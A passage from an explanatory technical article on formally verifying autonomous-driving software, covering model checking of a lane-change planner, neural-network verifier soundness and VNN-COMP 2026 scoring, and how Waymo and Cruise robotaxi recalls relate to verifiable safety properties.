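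König and colleagues call this fault Lead Vehicle Occlusion. The fault lies in the data that reaches the planner, so the sensors may well detect the hidden car. It is unclear what produces the acceleration in this scene. They describe the analysed excerpt as code that returns a lane-change decision, so the acceleration must come from elsewhere, perhaps from a speed controller they added to the model. They did confirm the crash by replaying the scene with the complete driving software.

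### Two cars moving into the same lane

In the second fault, called Double Merge, the ego car starts from a standstill in the right-hand lane while three other cars approach at 35 m/s. At the second step, the planner decides to move to the middle lane and turns on the indicator, then waits two steps while the middle lane appears free. But a car from the left-hand lane is also moving into the middle lane, and the two collide as it finishes its lane change.

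The planner checks only one lane to the left, and its gap data leaves out cars still crossing the line between the left and middle lanes. Once it selects a lane change, it also doesn't cancel the manoeuvre in time.

The published scene is extreme. The ego car accelerates to 10 m/s over five seconds and covers about 25 m. The other car covers about 114 m in the same time, so it must have started 80 to 90 m behind. In the last four seconds, the other car slows from 35 to 4 m/s, which means almost constant emergency braking during a lane change. Few drivers would do that, but the fault doesn't depend on such braking, because two cars can easily move into the same empty lane from opposite sides in ordinary traffic.

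In the real planner, this fault can occur with just one other car, because the driver can request a lane change. The mock planner changes to the faster lane only to overtake, so the fault requires a slow car ahead as well as the car that merges.

### Repairs to the mock planner

König and colleagues point out that listing two front cars per gap would not solve the problem of the hidden car. If the planner knows about $n$ cars ahead, all $n$ might leave the lane and reveal another one standing still. In their view, the planner must keep enough distance to brake in time even in the worst case.

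This also affects the distance rules for motorways. With Maierhofer and colleagues' parameters, a car at 30 m/s may follow another at the same speed with a gap of 11 m, because the car ahead also needs room to stop. If the car ahead swerves around a stationary vehicle at the last moment, the car behind has about 16 m left (the gap plus the length of the car that swerved) but needs 54 m to stop. The rule covers this case only if the stationary vehicle has been detected and the planner applies the rule to it too.

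Double Merge is easier to repair. König and colleagues suggest letting the planner cancel a lane change more flexibly, or extending the gap data to include cars that are crossing into the neighbouring lane.

They repaired both faults in the mock planner, giving it some additional signals to do so. nuXmv then proved that the mock satisfies `!blamable_crash` in the traffic model. They report no such proof for the real planner.

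*Artifact for "Towards Safe Autonomous Driving"* (2023) contains the toolchain, the mock planner and the traffic model, so outsiders can repeat the experiments with the mock and check other properties. They can't repeat the experiments with the real planner, so they have to take the developers' word that the mock resembles it in the relevant ways and that the parser correctly handles the real planner's code, which is ten times longer.

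### How long the searches took

The team agreed on acceptable running times of about two minutes for checking a single code change, four hours for a nightly run, and five days or more for a release. The table gives average times for the real planner from a period when both the planner and the traffic model were still changing somewhat. Many of these times are estimates.

| Other cars | Bounded search | Unbounded search |
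|---|---|---|
| 1 | up to about 1 minute (over 50 runs) | 30 seconds (6 runs) |
| 2 | up to about 1 minute (over 30 runs) | about 1 to 7 hours (over 50 runs) |
| 3 | up to about 2 minutes (about 10 runs) | 16.6 hours (2 runs) |
| 4 | up to about 2 minutes (about 10 runs) | 5.7 days (1 run) |
| 5 | up to about 5 minutes (about 10 runs) | not reported |
| 10 | 19.6 minutes (2 runs) | not reported |

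The averages include only runs that finished. Unbounded searches with three or four other cars often ran for days or weeks without a result, especially with earlier versions of the traffic model. Small changes to the planner or the traffic could make a search two or three times slower. Nobody could predict whether a search would end in a minute or in two weeks.

König and colleagues conclude that bounded searches are fast enough to check individual code changes, and that unbounded searches with up to four other cars seem possible for a release. The evidence for the second conclusion is thin, because every timed run was expected to produce a counterexample, whereas a release needs a proof. The times therefore don't show how long it would take to prove that a repaired version of the real planner is safe. The team found little difference in running time between the real planner and the mock,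 which is encouraging, but the mock is much simpler.

Bounded searches have a related problem. With up to four other cars, they finish within about two minutes when there is a fault to find, but once the developers have fixed it, the search has to stop at an arbitrary number of steps. The crash with the hidden car takes at least seven states, including the first, so a search that stopped after six states would have missed it.

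The number of cars may matter less than the table suggests. Every fault the team found appeared with at most two other cars. Estimates of how many are needed to represent all relevant situations on a straight three-lane motorway go no higher than four or five.

### Repeated alarms and upkeep of the interface

Until a fault in the planner is fixed, nuXmv keeps producing essentially the same counterexample. In continuous integration, if a repair takes three weeks, every code change in that time fails the check for the same reason, which can hide new faults. Developers would like to skip a known counterexample and get a different one, but the toolchain doesn't let them. König and colleagues found both faults in the same version of the planner only because they had forbidden the ego car to change lanes in one of the searches.

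The "aka" tags need some upkeep. Renaming a variable doesn't affect its tag, but a new input needs a new tag. Developers without model-checking experience handled the typical everyday changes, while an expert handled the more complex ones or the team split them into smaller tasks. If the planner needs a signal that the traffic model lacks, someone has to extend the model, which takes considerably more work. König and colleagues call the overall effort tolerable but don't report the hours spent or how often the extraction failed. The code they analysed had no loops or recursion, either of which might make the analysis much harder.

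A wrong tag could be worse than a failed extraction. If a developer linked the planner's variable for relative speed to the other car's absolute speed, the toolchain might still run, but it would check the planner with the wrong input. Replaying the scene would probably expose the mistake if it caused a false alarm, but a false proof would leave no scene to replay.

### False alarms and false proofs

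nuXmv may report an impossible crash if the traffic model allows behaviour that can't happen on a real road, and it may prove an unsafe planner safe if the model leaves out real behaviour. König and colleagues point out that no simplified model can rule out both errors. They tried to err on the side of false alarms, because developers can test an alarm by replaying the scene with the full driving software. All the counterexamples they published passed this test. They don't report how many others failed it, so the rate of false alarms is unknown.

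They also didn't examine how far the model errs on the side of false alarms, and in some respects it clearly doesn't. Other cars in the model brake at no more than 8 m/s², while Maierhofer and colleagues assume 10.5 m/s². A car that brakes that hard from 30 m/s stops in 13 m less than the model allows. The model also leaves out bends, slip roads and sensor errors. A planner proved safe in this model could therefore still crash in any of these conditions.

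The property also has gaps. It counts only crashes with a car in front, so it misses one of the main dangers of a lane change, being hit from behind. Suppose the ego car drives at 25 m/s and moves into the fast lane 10 m ahead of a car travelling at 40 m/s. Even if the faster car immediately brakes at 8 m/s², it would have to close 14 m before matching the ego car's speed, so it hits the ego car. Most people would blame the ego car, but `!blamable_crash` still holds. It would also hold for a planner that keeps the car parked. To exclude such cases, the team would need further properties about the space behind the ego car and about making progress.

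The study does not measure how model checking compares with ordinary testing. König and colleagues concede that ordinary methods would also have found both faults, but expect this would have taken much more effort. That is plausible for Double Merge, which depends on two lane changes happening within about a second of each other. Nobody had to think of this scenario in advance, because the search covers every situation the model can produce.

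### VIVAS: model checking as a source of simulator tests

The Bosch and CARIAD toolchain can't handle most learned planners. It could in principle read a neural network written in C++, but König and colleagues consider the analysis infeasible at present. Two of them work on another project that avoids this limit by using the model checker to generate tests. In *System-level simulation-based verification of Autonomous Driving Systems with the VIVAS framework*, Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta describe software they first developed for autonomous spacecraft with European Space Agency funding. They connected it to the CARLA simulator to test publicly available AI driving agents on motorways.

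VIVAS starts from a simplified model of the traffic and the driving system. To create a test in which, say, one car cuts in and then brakes, it gives nuXmv the property that this sequence never happens. The counterexample is a run of the model in which the sequence does happen, and VIVAS uses that run as the outline of a test. A coverage criterion determines which combinations of manoeuvres by the surrounding cars need a test.

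The outline leaves some values open. For example, it may give the time only as dusk, and VIVAS then picks an exact time between 16:00 and 22:00. CARLA runs the scene with the real driving agent, and an automatically generated monitor checks whether the run followed the outline and whether it satisfied the safety property.

| | Safety property holds | Safety property violated |
|---|---|---|
| Run follows the outline | test passed | failure in the intended situation |
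| Run departs from the outline | safe run in an unexpected situation | failure in an unexpected situation |

A run in the bottom row may mean that the simplified model is too inaccurate. If the model predicts that the agent will speed up but the agent brakes, a car that was supposed to cut in ahead of the agent may end up alongside it. The monitor detects that this is a different situation, so VIVAS doesn't count the run as a test of the intended one.

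The verdict comes from the simulated run, so the model of the driving agent doesn't have to cover everything the agent might do. This lets VIVAS test agents of any size, including their perception. But passing every test proves nothing about scenes CARLA didn't run.

This matters for a fault such as Double Merge. nuXmv could find the exact timing of the two lane changes because the model included the planner's logic. VIVAS could generate an outline in which two cars move into the same lane, but whether they meet in the simulator depends on the agent's actual timing and the values VIVAS picks.

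An earlier version appeared in *Automatic Generation of Scenarios for System-level Simulation-based Verification of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023). Goyal and colleagues describe the model in more detail and add experiments with additional AI agents and weather conditions.

### Other studies of automotive decision software

A team could also check planner code with an existing software model checker instead of building its own toolchain. *Benchmarking Software Model Checkers on Automotive Code* (Westhofen, Berger and Katoen, 2020) tested this approach on C code generated from controller models in Simulink, a graphical design tool. The open-source tools could decide at most 20% of the requirements, far fewer than their results in the main software verification competition suggested. The code's many floating-point variables made it especially hard to verify.

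Westhofen and colleagues then extended one of the tools, CBMC, with k-induction, which tries to prove that if a property has held for $k$ steps in a row, it also holds in the next. This simple addition raised the share to 63%, and a commercial tool reached 80%, so the low initial result was partly due to the choice of proof method. These controllers had no model of the surrounding traffic, so the percentages don't show how the tools would perform on a lane-change planner in traffic.

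Fritzsch, Schmid and Wagner (2020), in *Experiences from Large-Scale Model Checking*, used the model checker NuSMV to verify the arbitration logic of another large system, a vehicle control system at BMW. They used bounded searches to keep the number of states manageable and spread the work over several processor cores.

*Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) instead uses the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove the safety of several versions of a design for a module that makes decisions for a car staying in its lane. The proofs leave quantities such as speed or braking power as symbols, so one proof can cover many concrete cars, whereas the result for the mock planner applies only to the numbers in its traffic model.

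The 2022 study also found that small changes to the decision logic can create dangerous edge cases. Suppose, for example, that a car makes one decision per second and may accelerate whenever it still has room to brake. If it is travelling at 20 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s², it needs 40 m to stop, so it may accelerate when it is 41 m from an obstacle. If it does so at 2 m/s², it covers 21 m before the next decision and reaches 22 m/s. It then needs 48.4 m to stop but has only 20 m left. A correct rule has to include the distance covered before the next decision, as the RSS formula does.

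KeYmaera X can find such a mistake before anyone writes the code, when it is easy to correct. But the proof is about a handwritten model, which may no longer match the code if the developers later change it, as with the hypothetical model from Monday. Extracting the model automatically avoids this problem, but the planner must already exist, and its design may be flawed.

### Work since 2024

Michaela Klauck, one of the Bosch researchers, discusses the planner again in a summer school lecture, *Verification and Validation (V&V) of Autonomous Robots* (Klauck, 2025). She attributes the project's success to the automatic extraction of the model from production code and its integration into the developers' usual tools. She adds that engineers need help writing formal specifications and that someone has to validate the models. The lecture contains no new results for the planner.

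Most of it is about a newer project on robots, including a vacuum cleaner and an assembly robot. The project's tools turn descriptions of a robot's behaviour and surroundings into a model, then estimate probabilities from many simulated runs. For example, they might estimate that the robot reaches its charging station in 98.5% of cases, and give examples of failures. These estimates are less certain than the results of the exhaustive search that found the two planner faults.

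*Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) combines checks of a model with checks during operation for the controller of Autoware, which is open-source driving software. The code of the Bosch and CARIAD planner is not public.

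## Whether a proof holds for the software that runs in the car

König and colleagues extracted their model from the planner's source code so that each result would apply to the current version. For neural networks, the verified version usually differs from the one the car runs. Developers export the trained network to a file, for example in the ONNX format that VNN-COMP uses, and most verifiers treat the numbers in it as exact. The car runs a compiled copy of the network on a particular chip, which rounds its results.

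### From the exported file to the chip

Even exporting a network to ONNX can change it. ONNX defines the sign of 0 as 0, but a neuron in a binarized network has to output +1 or −1. A neuron that adds equally many +1s and −1s gets 0, so a converter that ignores this case produces a different network from the one the developers trained.

The car's software then has to shrink each camera image to the size the network expects. If two neighbouring pixels have brightnesses of 0 and 200, one resizing method averages them to 100 and another keeps the first and returns 0. That difference of 100 far exceeds the largest radius in the traffic-sign benchmark, which was 15. A proof about the network doesn't cover the difference, because resizing happens before the network receives its input.

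To save memory and time, developers often quantize a network, replacing its 32-bit numbers with, say, 8-bit integers that have only 256 values. If 256 values have to cover the 70 degrees of steering in Ghalan and colleagues' study, neighbouring values are 0.27 degrees apart. The steering property compares two commands, and rounding can move each by up to half that distance, so the difference between them can change by up to 0.27 degrees. That is about a third of the 0.84-degree tolerance, not counting rounding inside the network.

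The compiler and the chip also determine the order of the calculations. A graphics processor splits a long sum among many cores and then combines the partial results, and another chip may split it differently. The order of additions doesn't affect the result in exact arithmetic, but it can when numbers are rounded.

Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits. A neuron adds 1.00 and ten terms of 0.004, and the car brakes if the sum exceeds 1.02. The exact sum is 1.04, so the car should brake. If the chip starts with 1.00, the first addition gives 1.004, which the chip rounds to 1.00. The same happens nine more times, so the sum stays at 1.00 and the car doesn't brake. If the chip adds the small terms first, it gets 0.040 and then 1.04, and the car brakes.

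Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic keeps about seven digits, so the effect is much smaller. One plus ten terms of 0.00000004 comes to either 1 or about 1.0000004, depending on the order of addition. The worst-case error grows with the number of terms. A neuron that added up 7,056 terms, one for each number in the smallest steering image, could be off by 0.04% of their combined size, although a typical error would be around eighty times smaller. Such errors matter mainly when the output is close to a limit or when a small change in input can make a later layer's output jump, as in the binarized traffic-sign networks.

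### How the competition checks a counterexample

Rounding can also make it unclear whether a counterexample is valid. The output of the two-ReLU network from the opening example never exceeds 0.2 for inputs between 0.4 and 0.6. But 32-bit arithmetic can't store 0.6 exactly and uses about 0.600000024 instead, so the network returns 0.200000048. A tool could submit this as a counterexample to the property $y \le 0.2$. In 64-bit arithmetic, the network returns slightly less than 0.2 for an input of 0.6.

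Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that met the constraints within a fixed tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this changes the problem, because a property can hold everywhere in the permitted set and fail just outside it. One tool could then earn points for proving a property and another for refuting the same property.

In 2026 the organisers removed the tolerance on inputs. They now run each submitted input through the network with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running exported networks, and ignore any output the verification tool reports. The check has three possible results.

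| Submitted input | Output in the reference run | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the permitted set | Violates the property | 10 points, and tools that claimed a proof lose 150 |
| Inside the permitted set | Within 0.0001 of a violation | 10 points, no effect on tools that claimed a proof |
| Any other case | | The tool loses 150 points |

The class for near-violations exists because a verifier and ONNX Runtime can compute slightly different outputs for the same input. Without this class, a tool with a mathematically valid counterexample could lose 150 points because of a rounding difference.

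The reference run can't settle these borderline cases because it also uses rounded arithmetic. If the exact output exceeds the limit by 0.00000001, one version of the program may compute a value just above the limit and another a value just below it. Always using the same version makes the verdict repeatable, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the verdict still depends on the implementation. The run also uses the processor of whichever server each team chose, so two tools that submit the same borderline input could, in principle, get different verdicts.

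### Opposite answers on cruise control

The 50 instances of the nonlinear cruise-control benchmark include such a disagreement. α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each reported 32 proofs and 17 counterexamples. Since α,β-CROWN answered every instance, at least one counterexample from each of the other two tools is for a property that α,β-CROWN reported as proved.

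Ladner and colleagues' table of individual instances doesn't identify the disputed one, because it covers only the regular track and this benchmark was in the extended track. The scores show that the organisers treated the counterexample as a near-violation, the only class for which the rules give both sides full points. α,β-CROWN received 500 points, the full 10 for each of its 50 answers, and Vibecheck and PyRAT received 490 each, 10 for each of their 49. α,β-CROWN would have lost 150 points if the counterexample had been fully valid, and the tool that reported it would have lost 150 if it had been invalid.

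So two contradictory answers can still both earn full points, which was the problem with the old tolerance. The new rule ensures that the disputed input lies inside the permitted set, but the scores can't show which answer is right. The property may hold by a tiny margin, in which case α,β-CROWN's proof is correct, or it may fail by a tiny amount that α,β-CROWN missed because of its own rounding.

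For many driving properties, an error of 0.0001 is harmless. In the steering instance, it corresponds to 0.007 degrees. It matters more if the cruise-control benchmark checks an invariant, because a car that leaves the safe set by 0.0001 is in a state the proof doesn't cover. The designer could avoid this by requiring the next state to lie inside the set by at least, say, 0.001.

### Wrong answers from verifiers

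Some wrong answers come from ordinary programming errors. Ladner and colleagues count 1,135 incorrect results or missing counterexamples in the 2026 regular track, from eight of the 13 tools.

| Tool | Incorrect results | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 in sentence classification, 8 in SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 in sentence classification, 4 elsewhere |
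| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| Act | 10 | 7 in sheared digits, 3 in aircraft collision avoidance |
| SobolBox | 2 | Distance to a vehicle |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

A false proof is far more dangerous than a failed counterexample, but these counts combine the two. Agate's developer attributes its poor result partly to a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples. Other tools proved the properties that Act got wrong in aircraft collision avoidance, so its three errors there were also failed counterexamples. SobolBox's two errors were probably false proofs. It reports a property as proved if the extreme outputs it finds by sampling and optimisation stay within the limits, and its developer calls these results "high-confidence but unsound". The competition still credited SobolBox with 204 proofs, because it checks only whether an answer conflicts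 with a valid counterexample.

This method can't expose a false proof if no tool finds a counterexample. On the vision transformer benchmark, Act reported proofs for all 200 instances in about a second each, while the next best tool, α,β-CROWN, reported 123. Act may handle transformers unusually well, or it may have a bug. The competition results don't show which, because the benchmark's designers had filtered out known counterexamples, and they warn that the remaining instances may not reveal unsound tools.

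Two synthetic benchmarks address this problem. The α,β-CROWN team built some of SoundnessBench's 60 instances around counterexamples that are hard to find with standard gradient attacks. A tool that treats failed attacks as evidence of safety will get these instances wrong. Vibecheck found 39 counterexamples and made no errors. α,β-CROWN found 45 but received its only regular-track penalty on this benchmark. CORA proved 14 properties and left the other 46 instances undecided.

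For SAT ReLU, Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester generated 100 random logic formulas, half of them with a solution, and translated each into a small ReLU network that has a counterexample exactly when the formula has a solution. In a counterexample, every variable must be exactly 0 or 1, because any value in between makes one of the outputs positive, which the counterexample condition rules out. Four tools solved all 100 instances, while CORA gave one wrong answer and SuperSimple gave 14.

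Neither benchmark contains the sign functions of the traffic-sign networks or the transformer layers of newer perception models, so a tool could pass both and still handle those layers incorrectly. Ladner and colleagues also say they will explore using known answers as the ground truth. This suggests that in 2026, even on these benchmarks, a tool lost points for a false proof only if some tool found a valid counterexample.

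### A correct verifier and a different computer

A proof from a bug-free verifier can still fail on the car's computer. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the network's exact output, even though the verifier calculates with rounded numbers. It is practically sound if its bounds contain the output that the deployed software computes, including on hardware where the result may vary from run to run.

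The three-digit chip shows the difference. A careful verifier rounds each lower bound down and each upper bound up. If it adds the ten small terms first, it doesn't need to round, so it gets the exact sum, 1.04, and proves that the car brakes. But a chip that starts with 1.00 and then adds the small terms gets 1.00, so the car doesn't brake despite the proof.

Szász and colleagues prove that interval analysis and its variants, which tools use to achieve theoretical soundness, don't provide practical soundness. They also tested several well-known verifiers on networks they designed to behave differently depending on the computer that runs them, and every verifier was vulnerable.

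Because Szász and colleagues built these networks to mislead verifiers, the result doesn't show how often ordinary networks have this problem. A network that a carmaker trained in-house is unlikely to behave this way by accident, except close to a limit. But carmakers also buy components, and a supplier or an intruder could tamper with a network. In that case, a proof based on the exported file would offer less protection than it seems to.

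### Possible remedies

A verifier could add an error margin that covers every order of addition. In the three-digit example, each of the ten additions can introduce an error of up to 0.5%, so the computed sum lies between about 0.99 and 1.09 in any order. The verifier would then no longer certify that the car always brakes. But margins accumulate from layer to layer, so a verifier may fail to prove properties that hold on the real chip. Szász and colleagues argue that practical soundness takes significantly more computation.

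The developers of PyRAT, one of the tools in the competition, claim floating-point soundness. In the 2025 report by Kaulen and colleagues, the developers make this claim without restriction, and PyRAT ran on a server without a graphics processor. In 2026 they limit the claim to ordinary processors but chose a server with a graphics processor, so it is unclear how many of PyRAT's 2026 proofs the claim covers. Their short description also doesn't specify whether they mean theoretical or practical soundness.

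If the car runs a quantized network, engineers can verify that version directly. The advantage is that integer additions give the same result in any order, as long as the sum fits into the available bits. The traffic-sign network for 30 × 30 pixel images has only binary parameters, so its sums are exact on any chip if the images have whole-number brightness values. The other two traffic-sign networks also contain 832 and 2,368 real-valued parameters, which reintroduce rounding. A disadvantage of quantization is that it turns smooth functions into step functions, whose jumps loosen the bounds, as the sign functions did in the traffic-sign networks.

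Checkable proofs would protect against bugs in the verifier. The verifier would output its argument, and a much simpler program would check it. For the two-ReLU network, the argument consists of the split at $x = 0.5$ and a bound for each half. The checker only has to confirm two short calculations, which it can do with exact fractions, regardless of how the verifier found the split. The proof gets longer as the number of splits grows. For the disputed cruise-control instance, such a proof would have shown whether α,β-CROWN was right about the exported network, but it wouldn't have covered the rounding in a car's computer. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring checkable proofs as a long-term goal of the competition.

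In the meantime, engineers can set a stricter limit in the specification to allow for rounding. If 8-bit steering can shift the difference between two commands by 0.27 degrees, they can require the exported network to stay within 0.57 degrees instead of 0.84. They can estimate the shift from rounding inside the network by running the exported and deployed versions on the same images, though these tests may miss the largest possible difference.

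Every update to the network requires new proofs, because new weights make it a different network. A new compiler or chip can also change the results, even with the same weights. For small networks, repeating the verification is practical. The time limits for all 3,618 instances of VNN-COMP 2026 add up to 147.5 hours, or about six days on one server, and Ghalan and colleagues' steering certificates take a few minutes each. Closed-loop proofs take much more computation. Waite and colleagues' proof for a single corner took about 2.8 years of processor time, so a team with 1,000 processor cores would need about a day to repeat it after each update.

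## Failures in robotaxi service and the evidence a safety case needs

An update to one module can change how a car behaves in situations that another module handles. In August 2025 Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do, and some of its robotaxis then began to drive past stopped school buses. Waymo describes the problem in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). US manufacturers file such reports when they recall vehicles over a safety defect. A robotaxi recall is usually a software update that the company sends to its own cars.

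Recalls cover faults that surfaced in service and that a company or regulator took seriously. They leave out faults that engineers found before release, such as the two in the Bosch and CARIAD planner, so the share of recalls that a proof might have prevented doesn't show how often formal verification would help. None of the filings includes a formal property, so the properties below and the comparisons with benchmarks are inferred from the behaviour that the companies and investigators describe.

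### School buses and a new prediction method

Waymo designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, which include school buses. If a car yielding to a bus appeared to be in the way, the software could make it drive on. The feature had existed for some time, but according to Waymo it caused trouble at stopped school buses only after the August release. With the new prediction method, the software sometimes treated the car as impeding the bus, and the car drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out.

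Waymo dates the first known case to 22 September 2025. Its engineers identified the cause in October, and between 5 and 17 November the company updated all 3,067 affected cars so that clearing the way no longer took priority over staying stopped. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

The property that would have excluded this is short:

$$\mathbf{G}\big(\text{stopped for bus} \wedge \text{signals active} \Rightarrow \text{stay stopped}\big).$$

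This is an interaction fault, which model checking is good at finding. Let $s$ mean that the bus's signals are active and $i$ that the car seems to be in the way. Much simplified, the faulty rule lets the car go if $\neg s \vee i$. If the old predictor never set $i$ at a stopped school bus, every test would have passed. A model checker that allows $i$ to be true or false at any time would find the violation at $s = i = \text{true}$, without any images. But an analyst who had modelled the old predictor accurately would have obtained a valid proof that no longer applied after the August release. The filing doesn't describe Waymo's code, so it's unclear whether a model checker could analyse the real software.

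Testing could easily have missed the fault. Waymo's chief safety officer speaks of thousands of school bus encounters a week (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). If there were 3,000 a week, the 12 citations in about seven weeks amount to one in 1,800 encounters. At that rate, 300 staged encounters would have an 85% chance of showing no violations. The true violation rate was probably higher, since not every violation leads to a citation.

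Violations continued after the update. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a case in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car without passengers stopped for a school bus and sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

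A proof of the formula would not have prevented this if the planner took the value of "signals active" from the assistant's answer. The software would have satisfied the property given that input, even though the car broke the law. The model has to include the assistant as a component that can give wrong answers to cover this case. A stricter planner could keep the car stopped while its own cameras still detect flashing lights, but then no assistant could help when the car misclassifies a parked bus as an active one.

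In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo cars to find out whether the remedy had worked, because most of the school bus incidents happened after it (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). Waymo responded that it had received no citations since March.

### An officer out of sight

Another of Waymo's 2026 recalls concerns police officers who direct traffic by hand. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, it covers 4,488 vehicles and follows a crash on 8 May. A Waymo car stopped at an intersection when an officer signalled it to, but crossing traffic then blocked its view of the officer. When the intersection looked clear, the car moved forward and hit a vehicle emerging from behind a large obstruction. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese account of the filing,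 adds Waymo's explanation that the software did not reliably keep following the officer's order while the officer was out of view.

The car had recognised the gesture, so better perception of gestures would not have helped. The software lacked a requirement to remember the order. One extra variable $m$ is enough to express it:

$$m' = \text{stop} \vee (m \wedge \neg\,\text{release}), \qquad m \Rightarrow \text{stay stopped}.$$

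While the officer is hidden, "stop" and "release" are both false and $m$ keeps its value. A model checker could verify this rule in a model with a few states. The single-image benchmarks in VNN-COMP can't express it, because the current image doesn't show what the officer ordered five seconds ago.

Under this rule, if a lorry hides the officer at the moment of the release signal, the car stays where it is indefinitely. A designer could add a time limit of, say, 30 seconds, but a car that then sets off can cause the same crash. The car could instead ask a remote assistant, with the risk seen in Austin. A verifier can check any of these versions, but it can't determine which one the designer should use.

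A similar gap appeared on a flooded road in April 2026. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo describes an empty car that detected potentially untraversable water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and kept going. The missing requirement is to stop before the water. Braking from 40 mph at 4 m/s² takes 40 m plus the reaction distance, so this requirement also sets a minimum range for the detector.

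Waymo's interim remedy for all 3,791 vehicles narrowed the operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, weather, speeds and traffic in which the system is meant to operate. It excluded times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads, but did not change how the cars respond to water. In formal verification, the equivalent is shrinking the input set until the property holds. The remedy works only as well as Waymo's weather controls and maps predict where the water will be.

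### A pole, a chain and a closed lane

On 21 May 2024 a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over at low speed in an alley. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) covers 672 vehicles and lists four conditions that all had to be true for such a collision:

- the pole stood within the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the drivable surface
- the perception system gave the pole a low damage score
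- the pole was in the car's intended path
- no other object nearby made the car keep away.

So the system did register an object. The filing doesn't define the damage score, but the name suggests that it estimates how much harm a collision would do. Without something like it, a car would brake hard for harmless objects such as plastic bags.

CommonRoad's collision check contains the right property for the planner, since it rejects any path that touches an obstacle. But it would have stopped the car only if the pole was on its list of obstacles, which depends on the pole's damage score. A property for the perception system would require that score to stay above the planner's threshold for every view in a specified set of pole views. No benchmark covers a damage score, and describing all views of all poles is difficult, as it is for other camera and lidar inputs.

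An easier property to verify is that every known pole within the road has a hard edge around it in the map. A short program can check this for an entire city because a map is a finite list. Waymo's remedy included adding these edges to the map and updating the software.

A longer series of collisions involved gates and chains. NHTSA cited seven between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo reported nine more by December 2024, none with injuries. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 1,212 vehicles and attributes the collisions to how the system detected the objects or how it responded to the detections. It does not specify whether perception or planning failed in any given case. Waymo says the new software "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions but does not claim that it rules them out.

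Shrinking a benchmark's images can erase thin obstacles such as chains. A car traveling at 20 mph needs about 10 m to stop when braking at 4 m/s². At that distance, a chain 1 cm thick is one pixel high for a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. If the software shrinks a 1,920-pixel-wide image to the 52 pixels of the reduced YOLO benchmark, the chain is less than a thirtieth of a pixel high. A proof about that network could not provide useful evidence about detecting chains. Waymo's cars also have lidar, for which VNN-COMP has no detection benchmark.

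NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 Waymo vehicles and describes 13 entries into freeway construction zones in April and May 2026. In Phoenix, six cars failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven passed between the cones that closed a lane, because of planning (the software gave priority to avoiding other hazards), perception (it failed to recognise the zone), or both. Waymo's remedy addressed recognition and priorities and made the cars slow down when they detect a possible construction zone.

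All affected cars had the new software by 29 June. Between 1 October and 9 November, Waymo recorded 11 more entries into closed lanes, according to AutoSpies. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that California then barred Waymo's cars from freeways and that Waymo suspended freeway trips across the country. The property "never enter a closed lane" is easy to write for a planner that receives a list of closed lanes, but defining which arrangements of cones, signs and police cars close a lane is much harder.

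An earlier Cruise recall is a clearer case of a component failure. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029*, Cruise, then General Motors' (GM) robotaxi company, describes software that could wrongly predict how articulated vehicles would move. The property to verify is that the articulated vehicle's real position always stays inside the predicted area. Set-based prediction aims to ensure this, provided that its vehicle model includes the joint.

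### The Cruise collision and what came after the impact

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. Exponent, an engineering firm Cruise hired to find the technical cause, concluded that the robotaxi had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the other car, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

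The robotaxi then hit her, and she dropped out of the lidar's view. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* describes the rest of Exponent's reconstruction. The software misclassified the frontal impact as a side collision, after which it was designed to pull over, so the car drove on for about 20 feet at 7.7 mph with the pedestrian underneath. The software also got the car's position wrong and did not detect that it was already in the lane next to the kerb.

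On 7 November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 units of its collision-detection software (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086*, 2023). Cruise told NHTSA that the car's response to a collision depended on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The defect could make the car pull over when it should stay put, for example after hitting a pedestrian low on the ground.

A property that excludes the dragging is

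$$\mathbf{G}\big(\text{contact} \Rightarrow \text{stay stopped until someone confirms that nobody is under or against the car}\big).$$

Waiting for an answer after any contact doesn't depend on classifying the impact correctly. The car still has to detect the contact, and after a light knock it might block a lane for several minutes while it waits. Cruise's rule avoided that delay but relied on a classification that failed in a serious collision.

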